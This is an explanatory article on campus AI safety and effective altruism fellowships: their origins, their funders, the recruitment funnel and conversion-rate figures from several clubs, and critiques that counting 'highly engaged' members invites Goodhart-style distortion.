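# Persuasion Funnels and Conversion Metrics in Campus AI Safety Fellowships

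## How campus AI safety fellowships began and who criticised them

Campus AI safety groups are student clubs concerned with the risk that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, possibly including human extinction. They recruit mainly through introductory fellowships, which are free courses they run from a set reading list, with about six to ten weekly small-group discussions. Despite the name, participants ("fellows") receive no stipend or prize. Student organizers run the club, and a facilitator leads each discussion group.

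The fellowship format came from effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find and carry out the most effective ways to do good. Between 2022 and 2024, some organizers, former organizers and onlookers argued that EA fellowships worked as funnels, with each recruitment stage having fewer people and more commitment than the last. They also argued that students had less room to disagree than the invitation to a discussion course implied. Nearly all of this criticism concerns EA groups whose courses led towards AI safety, rather than clubs that teach only AI safety. Its relevance to those clubs depends on how closely they are related to the EA groups.

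### What happens in a fellowship

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that supports EA groups around the world, describes the standard EA version of the fellowship in its *Introductory fellowship guide to running and planning* (2023). It lasts eight weeks, with an hour to an hour and a half of reading before each weekly discussion among four to eight people, led by a more experienced moderator. Most commonly, organizers accept many applicants and split them into groups of two to five fellows, each with its own facilitator. Other organizers invite about fifteen people to one weekly meeting and split them among smaller tables, which can change from week to week. CEA reports that most EA groups run a fellowship, and warns that a poor one can put off people who might otherwise have become interested.

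Columbia EA (2025) estimated that the application to its autumn course would take six minutes. Applicants described a conversation that had changed their mind on an important belief, explained what they hoped to gain, and listed two questions that interested them (one of the organizers' examples was whether shrimp deserve moral consideration). Applications closed on a Sunday, decisions were due on the Monday, and the course began on the Wednesday. Sections of three to five students met with one or two facilitators for an hour a week, with a free dinner and games afterwards. Halfway through the course, the organizers scheduled a two-week break for midterms and for EA Global NYC, one of the movement's conferences.

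*The Future Fund Runs Out* (The Yale Herald, 2024) describes one session of Yale's EA fellowship, on critiques of EA, which its reporter attended. The assigned reading was a Vox article by a journalist who is an effective altruist. An undergraduate led four fellows through questions from a guide that Yale's organizers had modelled on EA curricula elsewhere, and he reminded them that the group worked far better when everyone did the reading.

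AI safety clubs kept the outline but changed some of the details. In 2024, organizers from 13 of these clubs pooled their experience and put the best length at around seven weeks, though without much confidence. Many fellows arrived without having done the reading, so the organizers voted 9 to 2 for doing it during the session. They also voted 9 to 2 for accepting fewer than half of applicants, and thought an application should take at least fifteen minutes. Some clubs had begun to require a previous course in machine learning. The Anchorage Daily News reported in July 2023 that the Stanford AI safety club's student-led seminar counted for course credit.

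Towards the end of the course, EA organizers point keen fellows to conferences, advanced fellowships and residential retreats, where newcomers and committed members talk intensively over several days. Harvard College Effective Altruism also offers its fellows in-depth coaching by the end of the semester. AI safety clubs tend to direct members to research programs such as SPAR, which pairs beginners with experienced mentors for a three-month project.

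### Two lines of descent

The older line of fellowships goes back to Harvard. In *Student group notes #6*, Kuhn credits a "philanthropy fellowship" with getting the membership of Harvard's EA group started. Its organizers built it around outside speakers invited by cold email. In the summer of 2018, their successors rebuilt the fellowship as a nine-week reading course, named it Arete after a Greek word for excellence, and gave the materials to any EA group that wanted them. Within a year, groups at MIT, Duke, Stanford and several other universities had adopted it. Columbia's EA group still uses the name.

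Arete taught cause prioritization, which means comparing problems to decide which one most deserves a person's time or money, and introduced AI only after several weeks on other topics. The *Introductory Fellowship* at Williams College opens in the usual way, with a week on thinking carefully about how to help, a week on how far charities differ in impact, using global poverty as the example, and a week on whether animal suffering should count. At Columbia, according to its former president, the fourth week covered existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects), the fifth covered longtermism (the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority), and the sixth covered AI. Some students settled on AI as their cause. The Harvard Crimson's *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?*, which describes Arete as the likely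 first step into EA at Harvard, mentions students who had committed their careers to preventing human extinction by AI.

The younger line began in January 2021, when Richard Ngo, an AI governance researcher, wrote the curriculum for AGI Safety Fundamentals. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's.) The course starts with the subject that Arete builds up to. Its early weeks introduce machine learning and the case that AGI poses an existential risk. Later weeks cover technical proposals, including reward modelling, in which developers train a system on a learned estimate of what people want, and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on work too difficult for people to check unaided. The last topic is careers in the field. The workload is heavier than Arete's, with two and a half hours of reading and exercises before each ninety-minute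 discussion.

The two lines overlapped from the start. EA Cambridge ran the AGI course online for students anywhere, and by 2022 nine university groups were running local versions. Columbia EA wrote its own AI safety curriculum while continuing to run Arete. An organizer listed the student groups with substantial AI safety activities that year, and all but three had "effective altruism" or "EA" in their names. Separate clubs came later, and many of them split off from an EA group on the same campus.

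The EA fellowship kept attracting participants after they left. Bluhm (2026) reports more than 130 sign-ups for Princeton's online summer course, enough to fill 14 discussion groups.

### Who supplied the money and the materials

CEA gave EA groups their manual and ran an online course for students whose campus had none. For a time, it also supported AI safety clubs through a mentoring programme for their organizers.

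BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs courses on AI safety, supplied the teaching material. It took over the AGI course, whose name had by then been shortened to AI Safety Fundamentals. In 2024, most of the organizers who shared their experiences thought BlueDot's alignment and governance syllabuses were a strong base for their own.

Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker started by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and now called Coefficient Giving. Its university fellowship paid student leaders as much as $80,000 a year, according to the Anchorage Daily News, with $14,500 for health insurance and up to $100,000 for the group's expenses. Few student societies pay their officers, so these sums set EA groups and AI safety clubs apart from most others.

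Kairos, a nonprofit that began in mid-2024, now does most of this work for AI safety clubs. Its first programme for organizers was the mentoring scheme from CEA, which Kairos describes as a recent spin-off from CEA's Groups Team. Open Philanthropy had already passed the funding of EA groups to CEA, and in July 2025 it closed its university programme and handed the funding of most AI safety groups to Kairos. Kairos then combined funding and mentoring in the Pathfinder Fellowship, which accepts AI safety and AI policy groups and refers EA groups to CEA. The terms look more modest than those of 2023. Under Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship*, organizers can apply for the cost of activities, such as computing power and pizza, and graduate students (apparently not undergraduates) can ask for a stipend.

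The scheme has more funding than ever, though. Kairos (2026) announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work across all its programmes. Its September 2026 job advertisement, *Head of Groups*, lists $9.5 million in funding for university groups over the next two years.

### How many groups there are

The published counts suggest that the number of groups grew, but they cover different kinds of groups. The organizer who compiled the 2022 list found 16 groups with substantial AI safety activities, and revised the figure to about 30 that November. Eight months later, the Anchorage Daily News gave a lower figure of about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe, but also mentioned "dozens" of clubs supported by Open Philanthropy. The newspaper was probably counting AI safety clubs, whereas the earlier list included EA groups that ran an AI course on the side. Organizers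 who compared notes in 2024 put the total at about 70, up from almost none a few years before.

Kairos's own figures also need careful reading. Around spring 2025, Kairos described a network of roughly 50 groups. That autumn it had 65 Pathfinder fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries, according to its public profile, but in a hiring notice from the same season it claimed growth "from a few dozen to nearly 100" groups. The smaller numbers seem to cover only the clubs it was supporting at the time, and the larger one every club it knew of. Kairos still gave the figure as "nearly 100" in September 2026, although Pathfinder had by then grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100.

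The number of clubs probably rose from a couple of dozen to a little under a hundred in three years. An unknown share of that increase came from EA groups' AI programmes becoming clubs under their own names. In mid-2026 the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a Kairos-funded project that looks for students willing to start new clubs, found existing ones at only 37 of the top 100 American universities.

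### The critics

The first of the two best-known critiques appeared in May 2022 on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruism. Its author, Theo Hawking, had known about effective altruism for years before he arrived at university, but he found the local group's manner so off-putting that he stayed away. He argued that student groups were pursuing committed converts at the expense of careful thinkers. His perspective is useful because he was the sort of person such a group might have wanted, and people who walk away seldom tell the organizers why. But he wrote from a distance, drawing on conversations with organizers and on the experience of four friends, only one of whom, by his account, had taken an introductory fellowship.

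Dave Banerjee published his critique in August 2023, just after resigning as president of Columbia EA. He had been through nearly every stage he described, as a fellow, a facilitator, a guest at one retreat, the host of another, and a paid organizer. He argued that the course and the retreats moved newcomers toward AI safety faster than their own reasoning did. Much of his evidence is about his own conduct, including things he regretted, which people rarely invent. He acknowledged that he knew other groups only through their organizers, mostly at selective American universities, and suspected that he was overrating the influence of facilitators.

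Banerjee's and Hawking's accounts are not fully independent. Banerjee listed Hawking's essay among the criticisms he had reread before he changed his mind about the movement, so they may agree partly because Banerjee described his own experience in terms he took from Hawking.

Other critics were further removed from the fellowships. Student reporters at Harvard and Yale wrote about their campus EA groups in 2023 and 2024. Paul Edwards, a Stanford scholar who had helped to create a class on preventing human extinction, objected in the Anchorage Daily News that the field vetted its ideas on its own online forums and cut out academia. In the same article, Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's work on ethical AI, complained that talk of extinction had drawn attention away from present harms. Edwards and Gebru criticised the movement and its ideas but did not describe what happens in a fellowship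 discussion.

No former organizer of an AI safety club seems to have published a signed critique comparable to Banerjee's between 2022 and 2024. The closest is the 2024 exchange in which organizers discussed tactics. They disagreed about whom to admit and how bluntly to talk about doom, but none had come to question whether the enterprise was fair to students. It is unclear why no such critique appeared. The clubs were young, and few people had yet had time to run one, leave and think it over. Former organizers who hope to work in a small field may also prefer not to criticise it publicly, or there may have been less to complain about.

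### Whether criticism of EA groups carries over

There are good reasons to think that some of it does. People moved between EA groups and AI safety groups. Gabriel Mukobi, who helped organize Stanford's AI safety club, first learned about AI risk through EA and had belonged to the university's EA group. Until 2025 the same grantmaker paid organizers of both kinds of group. On the application form for Pathfinder's spring 2026 round, Kairos asks whether applicants have been through CEA's accelerator for university groups or Open Philanthropy's old fellowship, which suggests that it expects some of them have. Both kinds of group use small weekly groups with a student facilitator and a set syllabus. Both also use residential events. The Global Challenges Project, whose three-day, expenses-paid workshops on existential risk drew students from EA groups, now belongs to Kairos.

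The inference is weakest where it concerns what students thought they were signing up for. A fellow who joins Arete to learn how to do good, and eight weeks later plans a career in AI safety, can reasonably wonder whether the programme steered them there, whereas someone who applies for a course called AI Safety Fundamentals knows the subject in advance. Such a course can still be one-sided about how serious the risk is or what to do about it, but critics cannot easily accuse it of hiding its focus. Banerjee also worried that fellows with no background in AI left Arete convinced that it was the world's most pressing problem, but this concern has less force at a club that asks for prior study of machine learning.

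AI safety groups and campus EA groups have also been moving apart. At the 2024 meeting, organizers voted 9 to 3.5 against the idea that sharing social events with their campus EA club was fine. Hawking and Banerjee were writing about EA groups before most of that separation. Their criticism of how discussions are led and retreats are run could apply to any club that uses the same methods, but their criticism of how a general course on doing good narrows towards AI applies mainly to the EA groups they knew.

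## The recruitment funnel and what its numbers show

The word "funnel" comes from marketing, and both organizers and their critics use it freely. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv advise other AI safety clubs to funnel first-year students into a low-cost introductory course, partly because students who are convinced in their first year can help run the club for several years.

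Their club, at Georgia Tech, is one of at least three AI safety clubs whose organizers have published enough figures to follow students partway down the funnel. None of the three is an EA group, so nobody can use their figures to check what Hawking and Banerjee described. The figures are still the best available guide to what a conversion rate measures.

### From outreach to a career

The first stage of the funnel is outreach. In autumn 2022, the AI safety clubs at Harvard and MIT advertised on the mailing lists and Slack channels of advanced mathematics and computer science courses, and asked well-connected students to message their friends, according to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022). Interested students then apply, and those who are accepted and turn up count as enrolled. They complete the course if they are still attending when it ends. The next stage is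 further programmes, such as mentored research projects, practical machine-learning groups and retreats. A few people eventually help run the club or start a career in the field. In *Establishing Oxford's AI safety student group*, Oxford's technical AI safety group gave its working objective as increasing the number and quality of technical people pursuing careers in AI safety research, although the founders later added that they had changed their objectives and no longer endorsed everything in the post.

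A conversion is a person's move from one stage to the next, and the conversion rate is the share of the people at a stage who make that move. The rates multiply across stages, so if half of the applicants enrol and half of those who enrol finish, a quarter of the applicants finish.

A stage of the funnel can teach, select or persuade. It teaches when people come to understand the subject better, whatever they conclude. It selects when people who were already inclined towards the cause stay and the rest leave, without anyone changing their mind. It persuades when people come out with a belief or a plan they did not have before. Any of the three can leave a club with a smaller and more committed group, so an organizer who knows only how many people started and how many stayed cannot tell which happened. Critics of EA fellowships object mainly to persuasion, particularly when organizers present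 it as teaching. People inside the field care about the difference too. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* lists "explaining rather than convincing" first in a short list of what helped in conversations with researchers.

### Harvard and MIT, autumn 2022

The Harvard and MIT clubs ran an introductory course on AI safety that autumn. Over 230 people applied, about 130 enrolled in 13 weekly groups, and about 60 were still attending around the start of December. So roughly 57% of applicants enrolled, and 46% of those who enrolled, or 26% of all applicants, were still attending near the end of term. The organizers did not say how many of the hundred or so applicants who didn't enroll had been turned down and how many had lost interest, so the 57% reflects both the clubs' choices and the students' own.

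More than half of the fellows left, even though the course was unusually well staffed. All but one of the facilitators had done research on their group's topic, and over a dozen organizers each spent more than ten hours a week on the clubs' activities. Attrition was significantly higher at MIT, though the organizers gave no separate figures. They were still working out why, but suggested that the reasons might be the later start of MIT's programmes, the lack of an office to meet in, fewer groups of friends, or students' dislike of the reading-group format. They also blamed the syllabus, which left interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, until the seventh and eighth weeks. It was many fellows' favourite material, but many participants had dropped out by then. A commenter wondered whether groups of ten were too large.

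All of these explanations concern logistics, the format or the order of the readings. The organizers did not include the possibility that students had heard the case for AI risk and found it weak. That may have been rare, but the organizers did not mention asking the people who left.

One organizer saw some value in people leaving. Replying to a student who had helped start a similar club at the University of Southern California, the organizer warned that any course on AI attracts people who are excited by the technology and care little about its safety. The clubs had a chance to persuade some people who would otherwise have worked on making AI more powerful, but the organizer did not want to teach machine learning to students who would do that work anyway. The syllabus opened with several weeks on safety, so uninterested students could "self-select out" before the technical part. Yet the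 post also listed the late arrival of the technical part among the clubs' mistakes. A student's departure in week five might therefore have been a loss or a sign that the filter had worked, but nobody recorded why students left.

The student from Southern California was instead concerned that many of the club's members were still not convinced that AGI threatened human survival this century, and planned to shift the syllabus slightly towards that argument. The student's stated reason was that members had not accepted the argument, although a club could make the same change simply to explain it better.

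The same clubs ran two small courses on AI governance, and 14 of the 15 people who started them (93%) were still taking part when the organizers wrote. That is twice the retention rate of the introductory course. The commenter who had asked about group size suspected that the governance fellows were already interested in the subject and that a larger intake would have had lower retention. If so, the difference in retention came mostly from who enrolled.

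### High recall and low precision at Georgia Tech

Georgia Tech's AI safety club received over 160 applications in the 2024–25 academic year and ran 16 fellowship groups of six to eight students. These groups had 96 to 128 places, enough for at most 80% of the applications. They met for ninety minutes a week, and after six weeks the fellows could apply to the club's research programmes. Yixiong and Parv described the fellowship as "high recall and low precision" because they estimated that over 90% of the club's current organizers and engaged members were past fellows, but under 20% of fellows became engaged members.

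Recall and precision are terms from the study of search and classification. Recall is the share of the people a club is looking for who take the course. Precision is the share of the people in the course whom the club is looking for. If 100 students take the course and 18 of them become engaged members, precision is 18%. If the club has 20 engaged members in all, including two who arrived by some other route, recall is 90%. Both rates count the same 18 people but divide by different totals, so one can be very high while the other is low.

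The way the club recruits would produce much of a high recall figure even if the course persuaded no one. Each semester the organizers invite promising fellows to join them, and the fellowship leads directly into the research programmes. If a club's fellowship is the main way in, most of its active members will be former fellows, whether the course changed their minds or only gave keen students somewhere to sign up. Some of them were keen beforehand. About half of the people who submitted a project to the club's track at the university's main AI hackathon later took the fellowship or became engaged members, and they had already chosen to spend time on AI safety by entering that track.

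A club can defend low precision, since most of the remaining 80% or more may have learned what they came to learn. A university lecturer would not call a student a failure for choosing another career. Whether the figure matters depends on what the club thinks the course is for. The course also takes up organizers' time. At Harvard and MIT, it took up most of the organizers' attention, and they regretted neglecting more experienced members.

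The Georgia Tech organizers planned to advertise less to undergraduates in 2025–26 and put more effort into graduate students, most of whom, they thought, already had the skills and needed only to redirect their research. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* also recommends selective programmes and a focus on graduate students and skilled researchers who could make a difference within two or three years. A club that takes this advice will probably see its precision rise because it admits people who were already closer to the field, not because it has become better at teaching or persuading.

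### A before-and-after survey in British Columbia

The University of British Columbia's AI safety club asked its fellows about their plans at the start and end of the course, which neither of the others reported doing. Lucy and Josh write in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* that interest in the club's first year, 2024–25, far exceeded their hopes. They had wanted to get one to three students really excited about AI safety, but 58 people applied for the first term's course, of whom they accepted 32, and more than 150 joined the club's Slack.

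After the first and last of the seven sessions, fellows rated their agreement with the statement "I intend to pursue a career mitigating global catastrophic risks from advanced AI" on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The average rating was 3.41 among the 22 people who answered the first time and 3.69 among the 16 who answered the second time. The median was 3.5 both times.

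The median of 3.5 is more informative than the averages. Because the number of answers was even and all were whole numbers, it means that exactly half of the respondents chose four or five, the two levels of agreement. The proportion who intended to pursue such a career was therefore the same after one session (11 of 22) as after seven (8 of 16).

The small rise in the average is hard to interpret. The answers were anonymous, so nobody can match a student's second answer to the first, and the average could have risen because less committed students had stopped coming. The first survey came after a session of the course, so the baseline already includes any effect of that session. Lucy and Josh admit in a footnote that Josh forgot to repeat the measurement the following term.

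Josh had half expected a much bigger change. He thought students might give their careers so little thought that strong arguments about AI risk would redirect many of them. As a facilitator, he did not get the impression that this was happening. He lists possible reasons: paid jobs in the field are scarce and competitive, the city has no significant AI safety organizations, some students face financial or family pressure, and people often need months or years to absorb the arguments. Fellows' behaviour was consistent with the survey. Nobody did the optional project the club offered during a mid-term break, and only two people came to a later one-day event, though it fell in the week before finals.

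Outreach may also have mattered. The founders began with a broad definition of AI safety that included bias, misinformation and deepfakes, and found that members who worried mainly about extinction were consistently outnumbered. Many of the others wanted to spend more time on present-day harms. Members seem to have kept the varied concerns they had when they joined.

This is weak evidence against the idea that an introductory course reliably converts students, because it comes from a handful of answers at one AI safety club. The founders also concluded that organizing "doesn't reliably change students' career plans". The survey measured only career plans, so it would have missed students who became convinced that AI might kill everyone without changing their career plans.

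### How the denominator changes the rate

Lucy and Josh knew of about seven former participants who were working in AI safety by the time they wrote. Seven is about 14% of the around 50 people who had taken part in the club's programmes, about 8% of the 84 applications for the two terms of the introductory course, and under 5% of the Slack membership. Josh claimed only that the club had probably helped to cause some of those people's decisions.

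The differences become very large when the denominator includes people who have only heard of a movement. Arthur Field, a physics student who helps run the EA group at Durham University, tried to work out how many active members a university group should expect. His headline figure was that 0.0026% of the people EA had reached became active. He started from a survey estimate that 2.6% of American adults had heard of EA. He applied that share to the United States, Canada and Europe, and a share 30% lower to the rest of the world, which gave him about 158 million people. He then estimated that there were about 10,700 active members by combining an older count, which he assumed had grown by 14% a year, with a guess based on how many people answer the movement's own survey.

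Dividing the second number by the first gives 0.0068%, so his working does not support the smaller figure in his headline. His prediction of one or two active members at a typical university comes from the larger rate, since 0.0068% of Durham's 20,000 students is 1.35 people.

Both numbers used to calculate the rate are uncertain. The count of active members depends on what "active" means. *EA Survey 2019 Series* reports one estimate of 500 to 2,000 people and expresses doubt about a method that would give about 13,000. The denominator is even less certain, because over 80% of Field's 158 million people live outside North America and Europe, and their number rests on what he called an intuitive guess. Leaving them out, on the rough assumption that few active members live there, would have made the rate more than five times as high.

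The bigger problem was the definition of "reached", which covered both someone who had once seen a news story about EA and someone who had spent eight weeks in a fellowship. When researchers pointed this out, Field conceded that his definition had been "lazy" and that a proper one would massively increase the estimated conversion rate for outreach. He had already described his result as a lower bound, meant to reassure organizers who felt they were failing. The one or two people he predicted are a tiny share of Durham's students, but they would be around 5% of a fellowship with thirty places.

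Conversion rates from different groups are therefore hard to compare unless they use the same starting population and final stage. Georgia Tech's "under 20%" is the share of fellows who became engaged members of a club. The 14% in British Columbia is the share of participants who went on to work in the field, a much more demanding outcome. Without these definitions, a reader could easily conclude that the Georgia Tech club was better at recruiting.

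### The case for the funnel

A funnel with low conversion rates may still be worth running. Defenders of such funnels rely on the multiplier argument. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Asya Bergal, 2026) gives the example of someone who can either spend a little time working on AI safety or spend the same time bringing an equally talented friend into the field for the rest of their career. If the friend joins, the recruiter has almost doubled the good they will do in their lifetime. On this view, one or two committed people a year could justify a club's whole effort, even if everyone else leaves. And if organizers cannot tell in September who will still be interested in May, they have good reason to admit widely.

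Bergal works on the team at Coefficient Giving that funds university groups. She accepts that the argument depends on how valuable the recruiter's own work would have been and how easy it is to influence other people's careers. She thinks influencing careers is quite easy, and her main evidence is her team's 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks, or seemed relatively likely to, about what had shaped their careers. One section asked them to name their four most important influences, without a list to choose from. University groups came first, with 82 people (25%). The careers organization 80,000 Hours came second with 66 (20%), and EA conferences came third with 38 (12%). Five people named the online version of the AGI Safety Fundamentals course.

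The result is impressive, since respondents could have named a parent, a partner or a book. It has also become a standard argument for this kind of work. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites the survey as showing that over 60% of respondents said a specific project of this kind was important in their choice of path. Bergal's own figure is 60%, and it covers programmes and organizations that her team was funding, including 80,000 Hours.

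Bergal acknowledges the survey's weaknesses. Her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organizations that do this kind of recruitment themselves. Respondents who knew that a funder was asking may have been more likely to think of projects it funded. Most of the influences date from 2020 to 2022, when many more people entered AI safety through effective altruism than do now. Many of the 82 probably had EA groups in mind, but the published category combines those groups with AI safety clubs. It also does not separate the influence of a fellowship from that of the friendships around it.

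A larger problem, even if every answer was accurate, is that the team started with people at or near the end of the funnel and asked how they had got there. The result resembles Georgia Tech's recall figure, and nobody can turn it into a conversion rate without knowing how many students had passed through university groups. The survey results would look the same whether the groups had enrolled 1,000 students, in which case the 82 would be about 8% of them, or 20,000, in which case they would be 0.4%.

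The survey also doesn't show how many of the 82 would have entered the field anyway. Bergal separately collected testimonials, which she admits are partly cherry-picked, and they suggest that the groups often helped people who were already interested. Adam Kaufman, now at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, had long believed that superintelligence would be frightening but had not expected it in his lifetime. He credits Harvard's AI safety club with surrounding him with people who planned to work on the problem. Gabriel Wu, who later led that club and then joined OpenAI, remembers its members spotting him early and pressing him to apply for things. Catherine Brewer, who now works at Coefficient Giving, met people through Oxford's EA group who cared about AI safety, argued with them, and guesses that they made Brewer take the subject seriously about six months sooner. In these accounts,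 the groups mainly provided company, encouragement and contacts, which a count of completed courses would not measure.

The sample consists of people who stayed, so it misses those whom a group put off. Bergal acknowledges in an appendix that this work can alienate people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, though she believes the benefits have substantially outweighed the harm. Hawking, who avoided his university's EA group because of its manner, is an example of someone alienated in this way.

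Clubs with more applicants than places could learn more than their recruitment numbers show, with little extra work. They could draw lots among the borderline applicants, then a year later ask both the students they admitted and those they turned away what they believed and what they planned to do. The British Columbia club turned away 26 people in its first term, but its founders do not report following up with them.

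## Counting highly engaged members

Some EA organizers judged a year more by how many students became "highly engaged EAs" (HEAs), the last stage of the funnel, than by how many finished the fellowship. Hawking's main worry about EA student groups was that organizers who tried to produce as many HEAs as possible would drive away careful, critical students. He thought nobody would notice, because the number of HEAs would still be rising.

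### What counts as highly engaged

*A model for engagement growth in universities* defines highly engaged members roughly as people who dedicate most of their energy to EA cause areas. Its author had co-founded EA Croatia and then taken part in the EA community in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The author argued that a handful of such people produce most of the movement's value, so organizers should aim to increase their number, preferably at university, before students are locked into a career. The author also argued that engagement spreads through contact, so highly engaged members should make up at least 30% of the people at every social event. The fellowship had the smaller role of getting newcomers to read and helping organizers spot the promising ones.

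The author also claimed that highly engaged members, who have changed their career plans and settled into the community, are less likely to drift away than people who are moderately interested. If so, a count at the end of the year measures engagement that lasts, but the author said this claim was based mostly on intuition.

CEA set a stricter standard in its third-quarter 2021 update. A highly engaged EA had to be motivated partly by impartial care for others, think very carefully about how best to help them, and take significant action, most likely through a career. CEA said it set a high bar for each criterion. Its staff either interviewed the person or looked for other strong evidence, such as a job at a demanding organization with close ties to the movement.

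The two definitions can classify the same person differently. A student who spends thirty hours a week running the club meets the first, but a CEA interviewer might decide that the student had never thought hard about the arguments. A civil servant who acts carefully on EA ideas for a few hours a week might meet CEA's definition without giving EA anything close to "most of their energy". CEA's *The concentric circles model* instead treats engagement as a mixture of interest in the ideas, dedication to acting on them and involvement in the community. It cites Bill Gates as someone who had endorsed some of the research without taking much part in the community. The *EA Survey 2019 Series* estimates that there were roughly 2,000 to 3,000 highly engaged people, counting everyone in the top two levels of its own engagement scale.

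### Who wanted the number

For its own planning, CEA aimed in 2021 to help 125 people reach the point of taking significant action based on a good understanding of EA principles, which it thought took most people more than 100 hours with good material. It arrived at 125 by estimating how many people had met the standard in 2019, adding growth of about 30%, and raising the figure further for groups it particularly wanted to reach. When a reader pointed out that the recruitment budget of $2.5 million implied $20,000 a person, CEA replied that this would still be a good deal. Later that year, CEA was aiming to increase the number of highly engaged EAs by about 40% a year.

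It is less clear that anyone required campus groups to report such a count. CEA made its own assessments, and it mostly published other kinds of results for new university groups. In its update covering late 2021 and early 2022, CEA reported 105 completed fellowships from a pilot with seven groups, along with high satisfaction scores from organizers and a few individual steps, such as one new organizer's pledge to donate and three others' attendance at a winter programme. CEA also tracked the share of highly engaged EAs who had a funded organizer in their city (36%), which measures CEA's coverage rather than any group's success. *University/city groups*, a planning page for research with EA groups, lists "creating highly engaged EAs" among the movement's key aims but notes that the university groups had considerable autonomy.

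The goal probably reached most organizers through advice, example and conversation. Some organizers may also have given funders a headcount in private grant reports. Either way, an ambitious student could easily work out what would impress people at CEA.

Organizers who wanted more highly engaged members needed to remember who was promising, what each person had read and when to talk to them next. They could record this in a contact database, which organizers call a CRM ("customer relationship management"), after the software that sales teams use to keep track of clients. Hawking knew of EA groups that kept one. CEA's operations team was building a CRM for internal work in 2021, but nothing suggests that campus groups used it.

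### Hawking's argument

Hawking began by observing that organizers can tell fairly easily when someone has reorganized their career around EA, but find it much harder to tell what a less engaged person will do with the ideas. He asked whether one committed EA in government was worth more than a hundred civil servants who had seriously considered the ideas and would take a call from someone in the movement. He didn't know the answer, but he knew that the one committed EA was easier to present as a success.

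An organizer can see each of the group's successes but very few of the people it repels. A student who comes to one talk and never returns seldom explains why, and if an organizer asks, the student has good reason to give a vague answer that ends the conversation. People tend to keep reasons like "you seem too zealous" to themselves. Other students never come because a friend has told them that the group is a cult.

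New organizers receive the target without the reasoning behind it. Hawking assumed that the movement's leaders had pictured a larger community that also reasoned and coordinated well. He thought that by the time this reached a student who had known about EA for less than a year, the message was only to make other people enthusiastic and have more highly engaged members by summer.

The result is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it. A school judged only by exam results can raise them by drilling pupils on past papers, but the results then become a worse measure of what the pupils know. Similarly, a count of committed members may be a fair sign of a healthy group until organizers try to maximize it, because they can raise it by spending their time on the people who commit fastest.

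Hawking illustrated this with two imaginary students at their first fellowship session. Alice has argued with communists, crypto enthusiasts and members of the alt-right. She expects people with a strange new view to have arguments she can't immediately answer, so she suspends judgement and disputes some of the assumptions. She is unimpressed when the facilitators thank her, don't really answer, and build the rest of the session on the assumptions she questioned. Bob arrives feeling aimless and would secretly like someone to tell him what to do with his life. The arguments amaze him. He isn't sure they are right and doesn't know how he would find out if they were wrong, but he wants them to be right because they offer him important work and a close group of friends.

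An organizer with one free hour and a target to meet will probably spend the hour with Bob. Hawking accepted that this might be the right choice in any single case. He worried about what happens when hundreds of organizers make the same choice year after year, particularly since some people like Bob become organizers and repeat the methods that worked on them. He argued that if a method produces ten highly engaged members a year and two of them go on to use it, it will soon account for most of the movement's growth.

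### A worked example

In this invented example, two EA groups, North and South, each enrol 40 fellows. In each group, 30 agree quickly and 10 are sceptics whom the organizers very much want to keep. North's organizers spend their spare time on the keenest fellows, while South's spend much of theirs answering objections.

| At the end of the year | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Quick agreers who are highly engaged | 9 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
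| Sceptics who are highly engaged | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Sceptics still in touch | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Sceptics who have left | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| **Highly engaged members in total** | **9** | **7** |

A funder who sees only the bottom row would back North, even though North has lost eight of its ten sceptics and South has lost three. Suppose that half of the sceptics who stayed in touch become highly engaged two years later. North gains one highly engaged member and South gains three, so both groups have produced ten. Four of South's ten are former sceptics, compared with one of North's. By then the organizers who wrote the first report may have graduated.

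The example shows only that the count can mislead. It assumes that North's methods drive away more sceptics than South's, and that keeping a sceptic is valuable enough to make up for the keen members South didn't gain.

### Does it apply to AI safety?

Hawking thought that the focus on highly engaged people broadly made sense for AI safety. He wrote that one person who works on the problem is worth more than a hundred machine-learning researchers who think it sounds important but won't change career. If a sceptic in the example who merely stays in touch is worth a hundredth of a highly engaged member, North scores 9.02 and South 7.06, so North's methods look right. South overtakes North only if such a sceptic is worth more than half a highly engaged member.

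This is a large concession, because many of the fellowships led to AI safety. Hawking tried to limit it by arguing that a few AI safety researchers have far more impact than the rest and that those few reason unusually well. If so, a group that lost such people to gain more ordinary recruits would be trading the best for the worst. That is plausible, but he gave no evidence that the best researchers had been slow to accept the case for AI risk. Some may have accepted it at once because they reason well.

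The concession also fits technical research better than policy. Hawking relied on a survey in which EA leaders ranked the kinds of talent the movement lacked. Government and policy experts came first and technical AI expertise sixth. An official who takes AI risk seriously without making it a career could still be very useful to a club that teaches AI governance, but wouldn't be counted as a highly engaged member.

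### Did organizers lose sight of the reasons?

There is decent evidence that inexperienced people were running EA groups. CEA's accelerator for new university groups asked for at least one organizer with 25 hours of exposure to EA ideas, about as much as a fellowship provides. A CEA staff member replied to critics that this was a minimum and that CEA screened applicants further. She also wrote that CEA had the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff for about 100 groups, too few to follow each one closely.

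*A model for engagement growth in universities* shows how a target can become more detailed than the values meant to guide it. The author gives percentages for the make-up of social events and recommends about one reading suggestion per conversation. The author also wants members to have high epistemic standards, meaning good habits of reasoning, and worries that ideas will lose accuracy as they pass from person to person. But the author admits that how to prevent this is "mostly a mystery to me".

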